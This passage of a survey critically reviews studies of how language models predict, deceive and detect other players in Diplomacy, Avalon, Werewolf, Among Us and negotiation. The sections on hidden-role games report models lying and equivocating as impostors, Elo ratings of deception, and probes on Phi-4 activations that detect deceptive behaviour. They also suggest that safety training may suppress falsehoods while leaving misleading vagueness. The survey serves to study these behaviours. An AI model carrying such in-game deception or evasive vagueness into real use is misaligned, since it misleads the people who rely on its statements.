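The drop for o1 is probably not a fluke, because it also did worse with negotiation in games with two, three and five models. With negotiation, o1 attacked much less often, in 12 of 75 moves compared with 64 of 161 without it, but 83% of its attacks succeeded, up from 44%. Its orders therefore did not become less competent, although Yao and colleagues conclude that social interaction disrupted its planning. In a separate game, o1 sent about nine peaceful messages for every one that encouraged conflict. It may have negotiated peace agreements that lost it territory, or its rivals may have used the talks to unite against it.

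Yao and colleagues also measured perspective-taking as the share of messages that acknowledged the recipient's viewpoint or needs. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest share, at 47%, and DeepSeek R1 the lowest, at 21%, although R1 did far better in the game. A message such as "I understand you're concerned about Italy" may be polite without accurately predicting what the recipient will do.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics in messages from human games: discussing moves, sharing information, reasoning, building rapport, apologizing, complimenting, reassuring and expressing personal thoughts. All eight correlated with larger gains in supply centers. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in gains. Eventual winners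 also used more of these tactics than losers with the same number of centers.

Negotiating well may help players win, but players who are about to gain territory may also have more to discuss. Li and colleagues found that language models use a different mix of tactics from people, and that training on human messages narrows the difference. Negotiating more like a person does not necessarily make a model better at predicting people.

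### Predicting other players' orders

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the closest test of prediction. Models had to predict the next board from positions in human games played without negotiation. In one condition, they received every player's orders, so they only had to apply the rules. In the other, they received one player's orders and had to anticipate the other six. The unit score in the table gives partial credit for each correctly placed unit, and 100 is perfect.

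| Method | Whole board correct, all orders shown | Whole board correct, one player's orders shown | Unit score, one player's orders shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 29.1% | 6.7% | 82.6 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5% | 7.5% | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the task | 65.1% | 20.8% | 84.3 |
| Assume the board stays the same | 1.7% | 1.7% | 81.5 |
| Assume the orders shown succeed and nobody else acts | 51.1% | 7.7% | 83.0 |

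Predicting the whole board correctly is a harsh test because the other six players start with about 19 units in total. A model that predicted each unit correctly 80% of the time, independently, would get all 19 right in only 1.4% of cases. The unit score is fairer, but GPT-6-Sol still did barely better on it than the assumption that the other players would do nothing. The trained Qwen model's advantage came mostly from phases in which players retreat or add and remove units. In phases with ordinary moves, it got 1.8% of boards right, about the same as the do-nothing assumption.

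These scores do not measure forecasting alone. The GPT-6 models also made many mistakes when they were given every order. In addition, each model had to answer with a single board, so a model that assigned equal odds to three destinations for a fleet could not express those odds.

Asking GPT-6-Sol to predict the other players' behavior raised its share of correct boards from 7.5% to 11.9%. This resembles the benefit of social chain-of-thought in the smaller games. Asking for these predictions helped the trained Qwen model much less.

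Ni and colleagues also measured how much better forecasts would help. A program generated up to ten sets of orders, and a small trained Qwen model predicted the result of each so that the program could choose the best. When Qwen was given the other players' orders, the program's choices were nearly as good as those made with the game's actual rules. Without those orders, choosing among more options brought almost no gain, and the chosen plans turned out worse than Qwen predicted. Good opponent modeling would therefore be very useful in Diplomacy, but its usefulness did not ensure that the models could do it.

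None of these studies reports separate results for how well models predict allies and enemies. Diplomacy suits that comparison because a model faces both on the same board in the same turn. It would be fairer to start with games without negotiation, because an ally who announces its orders is easier to predict even if the model understands it no better than an enemy.

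## Avalon and Werewolf: hiding a role and uncovering one

In Diplomacy, players know which power everyone controls and have to guess what the others intend. In Avalon and Werewolf, they must also guess who is on their side. A small group of players know one another and pretend to belong to the majority. The majority must cooperate to win, but most of its members know only their own role.

Avalon has a Good team and a smaller Evil team. Each round, a leader proposes a party to go on a quest, and everyone votes on the proposal. If the party is approved, its members secretly vote for the quest to succeed or fail, and a single fail vote makes it fail. Good wins after three successes and Evil after three failures. The full game includes special roles such as Merlin, a Good player who knows who is Evil, but the main experiments below leave these out.

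In Werewolf, also called Mafia, the wolves secretly kill a player each night. By day, the survivors talk and vote to expel a suspect. The villagers win by expelling every wolf, and in most versions the wolves win once they make up half of the remaining players. One villager is usually a seer, who can check another player's role each night. Among Us, a video game that researchers have adapted to text, is similar. Crewmates complete tasks on a spaceship while impostors try to kill them unseen, and everyone meets to discuss the killings and vote.

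Several studies of Avalon and Werewolf report that language models are better at hiding a role than at uncovering one. These games cannot show, however, whether a model identifies rivals better than partners, because identifying one group also identifies the other. For example, if Bob is Good and knows that exactly two of the other four players are Evil, then once he finds his two rivals, he also knows his two partners.

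### What a failed quest reveals

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) includes this puzzle. Two of five players are Evil, and an Evil player on a quest sabotages it with probability 0.7. Alice and Bob go on the first quest, and it fails. How likely is Alice to be Evil?

Before the quest, all ten possible Evil pairs are equally likely. Alice belongs to four of them, so she is Evil with probability 40%. The quest's failure makes some pairs more likely than others.

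| Evil pair | Pairs of this kind | Chance of failure | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 1 | 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Alice or Bob, plus one other player | 6 | 0.70 | 4.20 |
| Two of the other players | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 5.11. Alice belongs to the first pair and to three of the next six, so her probability rises to (0.91 + 3 × 0.7) / 5.11, or 59%. Carol, Dave and Eve each belong to two of those six, so each one's probability falls to 1.4 / 5.11, or 27%.

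Carol and Dave then go on the second quest, which also fails. Each party must have included an Evil player, so Eve must be Good, and each of the others is Evil with probability 50%. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 did not work out that Eve was Good. A typical wrong answer gives all five players a 50% probability of being Evil, which implies an average of 2.5 Evil players.

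This puzzle requires logic more than theory of mind. Whatever the sabotage rate, the first failure puts the probability that Alice is Evil between 57% and 63%. A successful quest is much harder to interpret. If Evil players sabotage 70% of the time, success lowers that probability from 40% to 20%. If they always let the first quest succeed to gain trust, it stays at 40%. Considering what Evil players want others to believe therefore matters most before any quest has failed.

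### Tracking roles outside the model

Rahimirad and colleagues built a system called GRAIL that does most of this inference outside the language model. It plays on the Good side in six-player games with two Evil players, and it has three main parts:

- A factor graph, which is a network of linked probabilities, tracks how likely each player is to be Evil and enforces the rule that exactly two are.
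- A small neural network estimates roles from parties, votes and quest results. It learned from the records of more than 100,000 games, without their dialogue.
- A language model reads the chat and judges whether suspicion of each player should rise, fall or stay the same. It also writes GRAIL's messages.

A fixed rule turns these beliefs into actions. GRAIL approves a party only if every member is more likely to be Good than Evil.

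The table shows how often Good won when each team consisted of one kind of player. GRAIL and ReCon both used GPT-4.1. ReCon is a scaffold that prompts a model to reconsider what others say. Each figure comes from 20 games.

| Good team | Against ReCon | Against DeepSeek-R1 | Against o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 45% | 70% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| ReCon | 15% | 50% | 25% |
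| o4-mini | 5% | 25% | 50% |

The full DeepSeek-R1 did about as well on its own as GRAIL did, so the graph's advantage is clearest with small models. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GRAIL won 75% of games even when it used only the graph and ignored the chat. When it used only the language model's judgments, its results got much worse as the model got smaller.

This suggests that small models are poor at inferring roles, but the comparison exaggerates the weakness. The neural network had learned from thousands of games how Evil players tend to act, and the language model had no such training. The version without the graph also reduced each of the model's judgments to "higher", "lower" or "same", so it could not express a strong suspicion.

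The agents had problems besides poor inference. An agent based on the 405-billion-parameter Llama model won less often than one based on the 70-billion-parameter model, because the larger model's Good players gave in when Evil players asked to join the party.

GRAIL also did well against people. Teams of three GRAIL agents and one human played Good against two human Evil players and won 67% of 15 games. Teams with o4-mini in place of GRAIL won 27%, though with so few games the difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance. When voting, GRAIL distinguished parties with an Evil member from all-Good ones more accurately than human players did.

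### Supplying beliefs without enforcing them

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, also estimated players' roles outside the model, but let the model decide how to use the estimates. DeepSeek's chat model played every seat in nine-player Werewolf games with three wolves. Showing the players these estimates raised the good side's win rate from 20.5% to 39% over 200 games with matched random seeds.

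Better inference may not have caused the improvement. The good side won 25.3% of games when only it saw the estimates and 31.3% when only the wolves saw them. If the estimates helped mainly by revealing wolves, the good side should have won more often when it alone saw them.

The players also acted against the top suspect only 21% of the time. That figure includes the wolves, whose top suspects are their own teammates, so the low rate is less surprising. When only the good side saw the estimates, its players followed them 37% of the time. They often had little to gain by doing so, because the top suspect in those games was a wolf in only 49% of cases, compared with about 37.5% for a random guess.

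The estimates did improve one decision, the witch's use of poison. The witch, who is on the good side, hit seven wolves in 29 attempts without the estimates and seven in 11 attempts with them. The witch therefore poisoned far fewer innocent players, although the numbers are small.

Gao and colleagues do not establish why the win rate was higher. The prompt without estimates still included the instructions about beliefs, so players may have done worse because the prompt was incomplete. Unlike Xie and colleagues in their hide-and-seek study, Gao and colleagues also did not measure whether the players' own forecasts improved, and a group's win rate can change for many other reasons.

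### Naming both Evil players

The strongest test of recent models is in *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In five-player Avalon games, a Good player called the Investigator reads the discussion and quest results, then names the two Evil players. Guessing at random among the four other players would get both right 16.7% of the time. The table shows how many of 25 games each model solved.

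| Investigator | Games with both Evil players named |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6 or 12, depending on the prompt |

These models are much better than chance at detection, although 25 games are too few to rank the best ones. They must also have learned a lot from the dialogue, because quest results alone were enough to identify the Evil pair in only 12 of the 250 games in the full set.

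However, the dialogue may have made the task unusually easy. In most of the games, software set the roles and quest results, and language models then wrote each character's lines using assigned tactics, such as sharing evidence or inventing facts. In the opening round, the most skilled Good characters used only cooperative tactics, while the most skilled Evil characters used only opportunistic or hostile ones. A detector could learn to recognize these styles without inferring what any character believed.

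Saad and colleagues also tested their detectors on 20 games played by humans. The trained Qwen model that solved 72% of the artificial games named both Evil players in only 35% of the human games. With the same prompt, it had reached 20% before training, but an untrained version with a different prompt reached 40%. Training improved the model's suspicions over the course of the human games, so some of what it learned carried over, but it did not reliably improve the final answer.

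### Judging an accusation and its source

In a real game, a player has to judge both a claim and the person making it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, using 1,224 messages in which one Werewolf player voiced suspicion of another or accused them outright. They ran 40 configurations of open models with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. Each model took the perspective of a village-side player and rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly wolf). It then read the message and reported how much each rating should change.

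Before they read the message, the models already rated true wolves as more suspicious than true villagers, by 0.8 points for the smallest models and about 1.3 for those above 10 billion parameters. The table shows how the ratings changed when the accuser was secretly a wolf. Positive numbers mean more suspicion.

| Earlier view of the accuser | Accused, all models | Accuser, all models | Accused, models of 30 billion or more | Accuser, models of 30 billion or more |
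|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | +0.96 | −0.52 | +1.00 | −0.43 |
| Neutral | +0.53 | −0.40 | +0.60 | −0.25 |
| Distrusted | +0.14 | −0.14 | −0.12 | +0.47 |

When the models trusted the accuser, an accusation raised their suspicion of the accused by 0.96 points if it came from a wolf and by 0.94 if it came from a villager. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models accept accusations from trusted players without considering that those players may be mistaken or lying. But a model that trusts two accusers equally has no obvious reason to treat their accusations differently, so the similarity alone does not show an error.

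The models' growing trust in the accuser is harder to justify. A wolf loses little by accusing someone, and the accusation can draw attention away from the wolf team. A player using second-order theory of mind would ask what the accuser wants others to believe. The smallest models became more trusting even of wolves they already distrusted, while the larger models became more suspicious of those wolves. So the larger models do consider who is making the accusation, but mainly when they already distrust that player.

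The experiment included no closed models such as Claude or GPT, so it may understate what the best models can do. It also showed each model its own earlier rating, which may have influenced the model's answer.

### Lies and suspicion, statement by statement

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) measured lying and detection in the same Werewolf games. After every public statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was. In 100 eight-player games, 72% of the statements that the other players flagged as deceptive were deceptive by the speaker's own account.

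The speakers labeled 69% of the statements deceptive, so an observer who flagged every statement would have both a precision and an accuracy of 69%. The players' precision should be judged against that baseline, and their accuracy, which Agarwal and colleagues report as 52%, is well below it. In random pairs of one deceptive and one honest statement, the deceptive statement drew more suspicion only 55% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

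The labels are doubtful too. Villagers marked 71% of their own statements as deceptive, close to the wolves' 76%, even though villagers have much less to hide. Yet elsewhere the paper reports that wolves deceived in only 31% of turns. Its detection figures also conflict, since the counts in its accuracy table imply a precision of 77% and an accuracy of 57%. The observers were evidently poor at matching the speakers' labels, but it is hard to tell how well they detected lies.

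Role labels avoid this problem because the game determines them, though they don't show which statements are false. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave five language models single statements from Chinese Werewolf games and asked which side the speaker was on. Half the statements came from ordinary wolves and half from ordinary villagers. With two labeled examples from each side, the models were right 61% to 70% of the time.

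They may have done this by recognizing habits of speech. Wolves used more words expressing certainty than villagers did, and more words expressing uncertainty. Wolves also scored higher on emotional language, almost entirely because of the Chinese word for "too", as when a wolf called two matching reports "too much of a coincidence". A judge can use such patterns without considering what the speaker wants others to believe.

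### Are models better liars than people?

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared 35 Mafia games between copies of GPT-4o with 28 games between people. They had GPT-4-Turbo predict the two mafia players from each transcript. It correctly named at least one in 52% of the GPT-4o games and 59% of the human games, and both in 8% and 13%, respectively. Kao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o deceived better than people did.

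The evidence for this is weak. The percentages combine transcripts that stop after the first, second, third or fourth day, so most games count several times. Even if every transcript were independent, a gap between 52% and 59% could easily be due to chance. Random guessing would also find at least one mafia player slightly less often in the GPT-4o games (38% compared with 40%), because those games had more players on average.

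The transcripts also differed greatly in length. GPT-4o games reportedly averaged about 29,500 words and human games about 430. Kao and colleagues point out that the detector did better when given more days of play, so they doubt that the length of the transcripts overwhelmed it. But more days also bring more votes and killings, which are useful evidence, while longer messages may add little. The GPT-4o mafia were also hiding among copies of the same model, so all the players wrote in much the same style.

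Rahimirad and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in Avalon. GRAIL was less confident about roles when its Evil opponents were people than when they were language models, and they inferred that people deceive better. This evidence is also indirect, because human players may just be less predictable. Neither study settles the question, and both used models that are now well behind the best.

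### Separate ratings for deceiving and detecting

The best-known evidence that models deceive better than they detect comes from Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), who ran 2,054 games of *Among Us* with 18 models. They randomly assigned models to play the five crewmates and two impostors in each game. They gave each model a deception rating for its results as an impostor and a detection rating for its results as a crewmate.

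The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If an impostor is rated R_i and the crewmates average R_c, the impostor's expected chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^((R_c − R_i)/400)). For an impostor rated 1600 against crewmates averaging 1500, the chance is 64%. A win adds 32 × (1 − 0.64), or about 12 points, to the impostor's rating, and a loss subtracts about 20.

Models trained to reason at length had much higher deception ratings than the others, but their detection ratings were no higher. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier models have improved more at deceiving than at detecting deception.

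The game's unequal team sizes could produce much of this pattern. Suppose a team's strength is the average of its members' abilities. A model 100 points better than the rest raises the strength of a two-impostor team by 50 points, but raises a five-crewmate team's by only 20. Its results as an impostor will therefore stand out more, even if it is equally good at both roles. For the same reason, a weak model will look especially weak as an impostor.

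The ratings also don't measure how often players lie or catch lies, because crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone, and impostors can win by killing enough crewmates or by lasting until time runs out. Opponents' mistakes can distort such ratings further, as they have in Secret Mafia, which some evaluations use.

Good lying may still account for some of the reasoning models' success. According to the summary in *Lies We Can See* (2026), stronger models deceived better in Hoodwinked, a similar text game from 2023, mainly because they were more persuasive in discussion. This is more direct evidence about deception than a win rate, but it does not show how well those models predicted what would persuade the other players.

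Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can detect deception much more easily than the other players, who have only the model's words and visible actions to go on. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes on the activity of Phi-4, a small open model, as it processed honest and dishonest answers to prompts outside the game. The best probes almost always scored deceptive behavior in Among Us higher than other behavior.

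### Vague answers more than false ones

An impostor in Among Us may not need an elaborate lie. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) studied 1,100 games in which Llama 3.2 played every role. Another language model classified 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation (vague or noncommittal language that misleads), 2.2% as outright falsehoods, and 0.7% as concealment. The rest had no usable classification.

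For example, an impostor who has just killed someone in Storage might say, "I was near there earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." This gives the others little to check, and the impostor can say it without predicting how any particular crewmate will react.

Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages models from stating falsehoods but still lets them be vague. Llama might also be vague out of habit. Equivocation was the most common category for both crewmates and impostors, and no category covered honest uncertainty. The figures therefore show that open lies were rare, but they don't show that nine tenths of the vague statements were attempts to deceive.

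Equivocation was more common in games with more expulsions. This may mean that impostors became evasive under pressure, but longer games could also produce more equivocation and more expulsions. None of the three kinds of deception reliably predicted who won.

### How much of the gap comes from the task?

A liar knows the truth and only needs a story that others can't disprove, while a player trying to find the liar has to infer the truth from incomplete evidence, some of it false. That player must then persuade enough partners to vote the right way, so the villagers can lose even if one of them has identified every wolf. Milkowski and Weninger make a similar point about Among Us, where impostors only need to stay hidden while the crew must finish tasks and vote accurately.

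The rules can give wolves a large advantage even if nobody lies or reasons. In WOLF's games, two of the eight players are wolves and play begins at night. Suppose the wolves kill a villager every night, the group expels a random player every day, and no special role has any effect. Seven players remain on the first day. The vote removes a wolf with probability 2/7, after which the villagers win 7/15 of the time. It removes a villager with probability 5/7, after which they win 2/15 of the time. The villagers' overall chance of winning is 2/7 × 7/15 + 5/7 × 2/15, or about 23%, so the wolves win about 77% of the time.

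In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the wolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10 and 20 had no declared winner. The wolves' success is not evidence that they were skilled liars, but the villagers' ten wins suggest that the villagers gained little from their discussions. In the nine-player game that Gao and colleagues used, random play would give the good side only about a 3% chance of winning. Without the belief estimates, the good side won 20.5% of games, which is much better than chance, though its special roles probably helped.

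The side that hides its roles does not always win either. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides in Rahimirad and colleagues' Avalon games, Good won 70% of the time. R1 was also the best of the three unaided players on the Good side, while ReCon was the hardest Evil player for Good to beat. From the Among Us ratings, one would expect the reverse, since R1 is a reasoning model and ReCon was using a model that is not. With 20 games per pairing, the result is only suggestive, but it makes it hard to claim as a general rule that models deceive better than they detect.

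None of these studies scores the hidden players' forecasts. A wolf that survives may have understood what the villagers believed, or it may have said something vague while they expelled the wrong player. To separate modeling from the difficulty of the task, researchers would need to score forecasts on both sides. They could ask a wolf how likely each player is to vote against it, and a villager how likely each player is to be a wolf. These questions also differ in difficulty, so researchers would need to compare each model's answers with those of a good statistical predictor that had the same information.

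## Negotiation: knowing what the other side wants and using it

Avalon and Werewolf mostly reward players for finding out who their enemies are. Negotiators already know who the other side is, but usually not what it values most. If they find out, they can look for a deal that suits both sides better or take a larger share for themselves. Researchers can therefore measure how accurately a model identifies the other side's priorities separately from how much it gains from that information.

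### A trade in numbers

Suppose Alice wants to hire Bob, and they have to settle his salary and how much he works from home. Alice wants a low salary and Bob in the office, and Bob wants the opposite. Alice earns 70 points for getting her way completely on salary and 30 for getting it on office time. Bob earns 30 points for getting his way completely on salary and 70 for getting it on working from home. A compromise on an issue earns each side a proportional part of its points. Neither knows the other's points, and each would get 40 by walking away.

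| Deal | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They split both issues evenly | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Alice gets her way on salary, Bob on working from home | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Alice gets her way on salary and 40% of her way on office time | 82 | 42 | 124 |

If Alice assumes that Bob's priorities match hers, she will think he loses a point for every point she gains, so the even split looks as good as any other deal. If she knows he cares more about working from home, she can offer that in exchange for a low salary, and both earn 70 points. She can also press further, as in the third deal. Bob then earns 60% of 70, or 42 points, which is still more than he would get by walking away.

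*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures a deal by what each side gains over walking away. By that measure, the two sides together gain 20 points from the even split, 60 from the trade and 44 from the third deal, where Alice gets 42 of the 44.

For the third deal, Alice has to know Bob's priorities and also judge how little he will accept. If he would walk away from anything below 45 points, she ends up with 40 points instead of 70. The deal also shows why Bob might hide his priorities. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) notes that exchanging information can raise joint gains, but negotiators often withhold it.

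### Reading priorities from offers

A negotiator's offers can reveal what they value, even if they say nothing else. If Bob keeps lowering his salary demands but insists on working from home, working from home probably matters more to him. *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling* (Kuru, Doğru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could make such inferences. In 120 tasks, each model read one side's offers from a negotiation between two programs and estimated how much that side valued each issue and option. The researchers ranked all possible deals by the estimated values and by the true values, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

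They compared the models against a simple counting rule. The rule gives an issue more weight whenever an offer leaves it unchanged, especially early on, and rates an option more highly the more often it appears in offers.

| Scenario | Conflict between the two sides | Correlation, eight models | Correlation, counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.22 | 0.71–0.80 | 0.71 |
| Holiday | 0.28 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.76 |
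| Fruit | 0.28 | 0.70–0.83 | 0.77 |
| Energy | 0.31 | 0.56–0.76 | 0.74 |
| Island | 0.56 | 0.58–0.85 | 0.90 |

The models inferred a lot about the other side's preferences from a few offers, but Kuru and colleagues somewhat overstate the results when they conclude that the models generally outperform the traditional methods. The counting rule's correlation averages 0.78 over the five scenarios, and that of the best model, o4-mini, averages 0.76. Some models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did estimate the actual values of deals more accurately than the rule. The prompt also gave the models the rule's main assumptions, including that issues which rarely change matter more.

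Greater conflict did not lead to better modeling. In Island, the most adversarial scenario, every model did worse than the counting rule, so the models missed information in the offers. However, Island also has eight issues, while the other scenarios have four, so conflict may not be why the models did worse there.

### Knowing the priorities without profiting

Researchers can tell a model what the other side wants so that it doesn't have to infer it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The copies had to agree on ten terms, including price, model, delivery date and warranty, and each side's priorities varied at random between negotiations. An informed agent received a list of the other side's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. The prompt also advised it to use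 these priorities as leverage and never to concede anything without getting something in return.

Each row of the table shows average scores over 100 negotiations. A score of 0 means a side did no better than it would have by walking away, and 1 means it got its ideal deal.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer | Seller | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
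| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the gain one would expect from the extra information. DeepSeek-R1 produced a similar result, with the buyer gaining 0.070 and the seller losing 0.016.

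These averages appear to leave out failed negotiations, which were more common when only the seller was informed. If failures count as 0, informing the seller leaves the Qwen buyer's score at about 0.56 and lowers the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31. DeepSeek-R1's failure rate barely changed, so its buyer still gains when the seller is informed. Whether or not failures are counted, the informed seller does no better than an uninformed one.

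When both sides knew each other's priorities, their deals came closer to being efficient, meaning that no other deal would make one side better off without hurting the other. In the example, knowing Bob's priorities moved the agents a little toward the mutually beneficial trade, but it did not help Alice take the larger share.

The agents evidently noticed the information in their prompts about the other side's priorities. Another language model extracted their beliefs about the other side from their written reasoning, and counted a belief as correct if it named one of the other side's five main priorities and the right direction. Informed buyers' accuracy passed 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, and one buyer listed the seller's three most important priorities before the first offer. This shows that the agents read and remembered what they were told, which is much easier than inferring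 it.

Cosentino and colleagues then checked whether agents got anything in return for their concessions. When an agent moved its offer toward what it thought the other side wanted, the same offer was usually no better for the agent on its own priorities, and was often worse. When only one side was informed, that side tended to get less in return. This measure would miss cases where the other side made a concession in return a turn later, but the final deals support the finding. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as those who did not, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

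The first price proposed predicted the final price much better than either side's priorities did. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports the same anchoring on opening offers in other frontier models. When the final price depends mainly on the first offer, an agent gains little from modeling the other side.

The instructions may be part of the problem. Informed agents were told to exploit what they knew, but every agent was also told that making a deal was important and that almost any deal was better than none. A seller following the advice to make a deal has reason to give the buyer what the buyer wants.

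The researchers also had agents plan a trade before each offer by naming something to concede and something to demand. This did not make deals more efficient, and among informed agents, failures rose from 13% to 20%. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a larger down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered accessories in return for moving the allowance back to $5,000, so they made no progress even though each proposal was reasonable by itself.

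### How a reader's own stake changes its estimate

Agents in ordinary negotiations have to infer the other side's priorities, and their own interests may affect what they infer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, tested this with 160 negotiations between models from two families. Each negotiation had five issues with five options each:

- Two issues mattered more to one side than to the other, so the sides could trade them.
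- The sides had equal and opposite interests in one issue.
- They wanted the same outcome on another, so they only had to notice.
- One issue mattered little to either side.

The agents reached a deal 96.2% of the time, but only 0.7% of deals were efficient. The average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value, and 76.6% of deals missed the best option on the issue where the two sides' interests fully agreed. A package drawn at random from those acceptable to both sides would lose 24.1% on average and miss that option 75.2% of the time. The agents therefore did slightly better than random choice on joint value, but no better at finding their common interest. The loss was similar whether agents were allowed to misrepresent their priorities (21.6%) or told to be honest (19.5%).

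The researchers then kept the transcripts unchanged and gave a single model 2,880 questionnaires about them. In the basic version, the model took one side's view and estimated the other side's priorities. It named the other side's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess among five issues. It recognized the shared interest 36.9% of the time.

In the most important test, the model read the transcript as an outsider and estimated one person's priorities. The model had its own private point table, which either matched that person's or was the reverse of it. It identified the top priority 66.6% of the time with the matching table and 51.6% with the reversed one, although the transcript was identical and a reader relying only on that evidence would have given the same answer both times.

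Li and colleagues call this projection, because the reader partly attributes its own priorities to someone else. Rewriting the person's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone had less effect, changing accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, and describing the person as senior or junior had no effect.

This comparison directly tests whether incentives alter modeling, because the researchers changed only the reader's interests, and the estimates changed too. Most comparisons between competitive and cooperative games also change the rules, the evidence and the difficulty of the task. Those stayed the same here, so they cannot explain the 15-point difference.

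However, the two tables changed how similar the reader's priorities were to the other person's, not whether the two were rivals, so the result does not show that rivalry improves or harms modeling. In the hiring example, Alice and Bob would conflict most if both cared most about salary, and Alice would then be right about Bob if she projected her own priorities onto him. The trade depends on their priorities being different, so projection would mislead her there. In a common-payoff game, partners have the same goals by definition, so projection is correct. A model that simply projects could therefore seem better at modeling rivals in one game and partners in another, without inferring anything.

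Projection doesn't explain all of the poor deals either. A negotiator who assumed that the other side wanted the same outcomes would easily find the shared interest, but the reader recognized it only 34.1% of the time with one table and 35.3% with the other. Human negotiators often assume conflict where none exists, and the models may have learned to do the same.

In a second-order test, agents were asked what the other side believed about their priorities. Their answers matched the other side's reported belief 72.5% of the time, even though that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues infer that agents follow the conversation better than they follow the other side's thinking. But the same model answered for both sides, so some of the agreement may come from it interpreting the same transcript the same way twice.

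More accurate estimates were only weakly associated with better deals. Negotiations in the more accurate half lost 20.0% of joint value, compared with 21.3% in the other half. The researchers measured accuracy after the negotiation, so better modeling may not explain even this small difference.

### Separating interpretation from calculation

One response to unreliable estimates is to use the language model only to interpret what people say, and to calculate their likely priorities separately. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, do this with Bayes' rule. Their method starts with a list of hypotheses about what the other side values and updates the probability of each one after every turn:

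1. The language model identifies which issue or option a statement concerns and whether the speaker supports or opposes it.
2. A formula calculates how likely that statement is under each hypothesis. If an issue has 70% of the total weight, the chance that the speaker expresses a preference for it is 0.7.
3. A second formula does the same for the offer. It assumes that negotiators start with high demands and gradually concede, so a hypothesis fits well if the offer would give the other side about what it should be aiming for at that stage.
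4. Bayes' rule combines both likelihoods with the earlier probability.

Suppose Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to put 70% or 30% of his weight on working from home. When he says that working from home matters to him, her probability for the higher weight rises from 50% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3), or 70%. If his next offer is three times as likely under the higher weight as under the lower one, her probability rises to (0.7 × 3) / (0.7 × 3 + 0.3), or about 88%.

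Konishi and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 in a six-party negotiation about a sports facility. All six parties could accept only three of the 720 possible deals. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the lead party's estimates and the true values. The other columns show how often all six parties agreed in 500 negotiations. Without explicit estimates, they agreed 37% of the time.

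| Source of the estimates | Error | All agreed, only the leader estimating | All agreed, every party estimating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, offers and statements | 159 | 46% | 62% |
| Bayes' rule, offers only | 189 | 45% | 56% |
| Language model directly | 163 | 40% | 32% |

The combined method led to the most agreements, but accuracy does not explain its success. The language model's direct estimates were nearly as accurate as the combined method's and more accurate than those based only on offers, yet they led to the fewest agreements. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method helped because its errors were more evenly spread across the parties, but the offers-only method did well even though its errors were the most uneven. Another possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that Bayesian estimates are easier to act on because they change gradually, whereas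 a model's estimates may be inconsistent if it makes them afresh each round.

The method also assumes that people tell the truth about their priorities. That assumption is safer with a partner than with a rival. For example, Bob might exaggerate his interest in salary so that he can later "give it up" in return for working from home.

### Inference, use or both

The evidence so far suggests that models infer the other side's priorities imperfectly and let their own interests influence the inference, and that even agents told the correct priorities may not benefit. In hide-and-seek, GPT-5.4 chose much better when it was told what its opponent actually believed, but there the best move followed from the belief in a single step. In a negotiation, an agent has to turn knowledge of the other side's priorities into a series of offers, each of which depends on the last reply.

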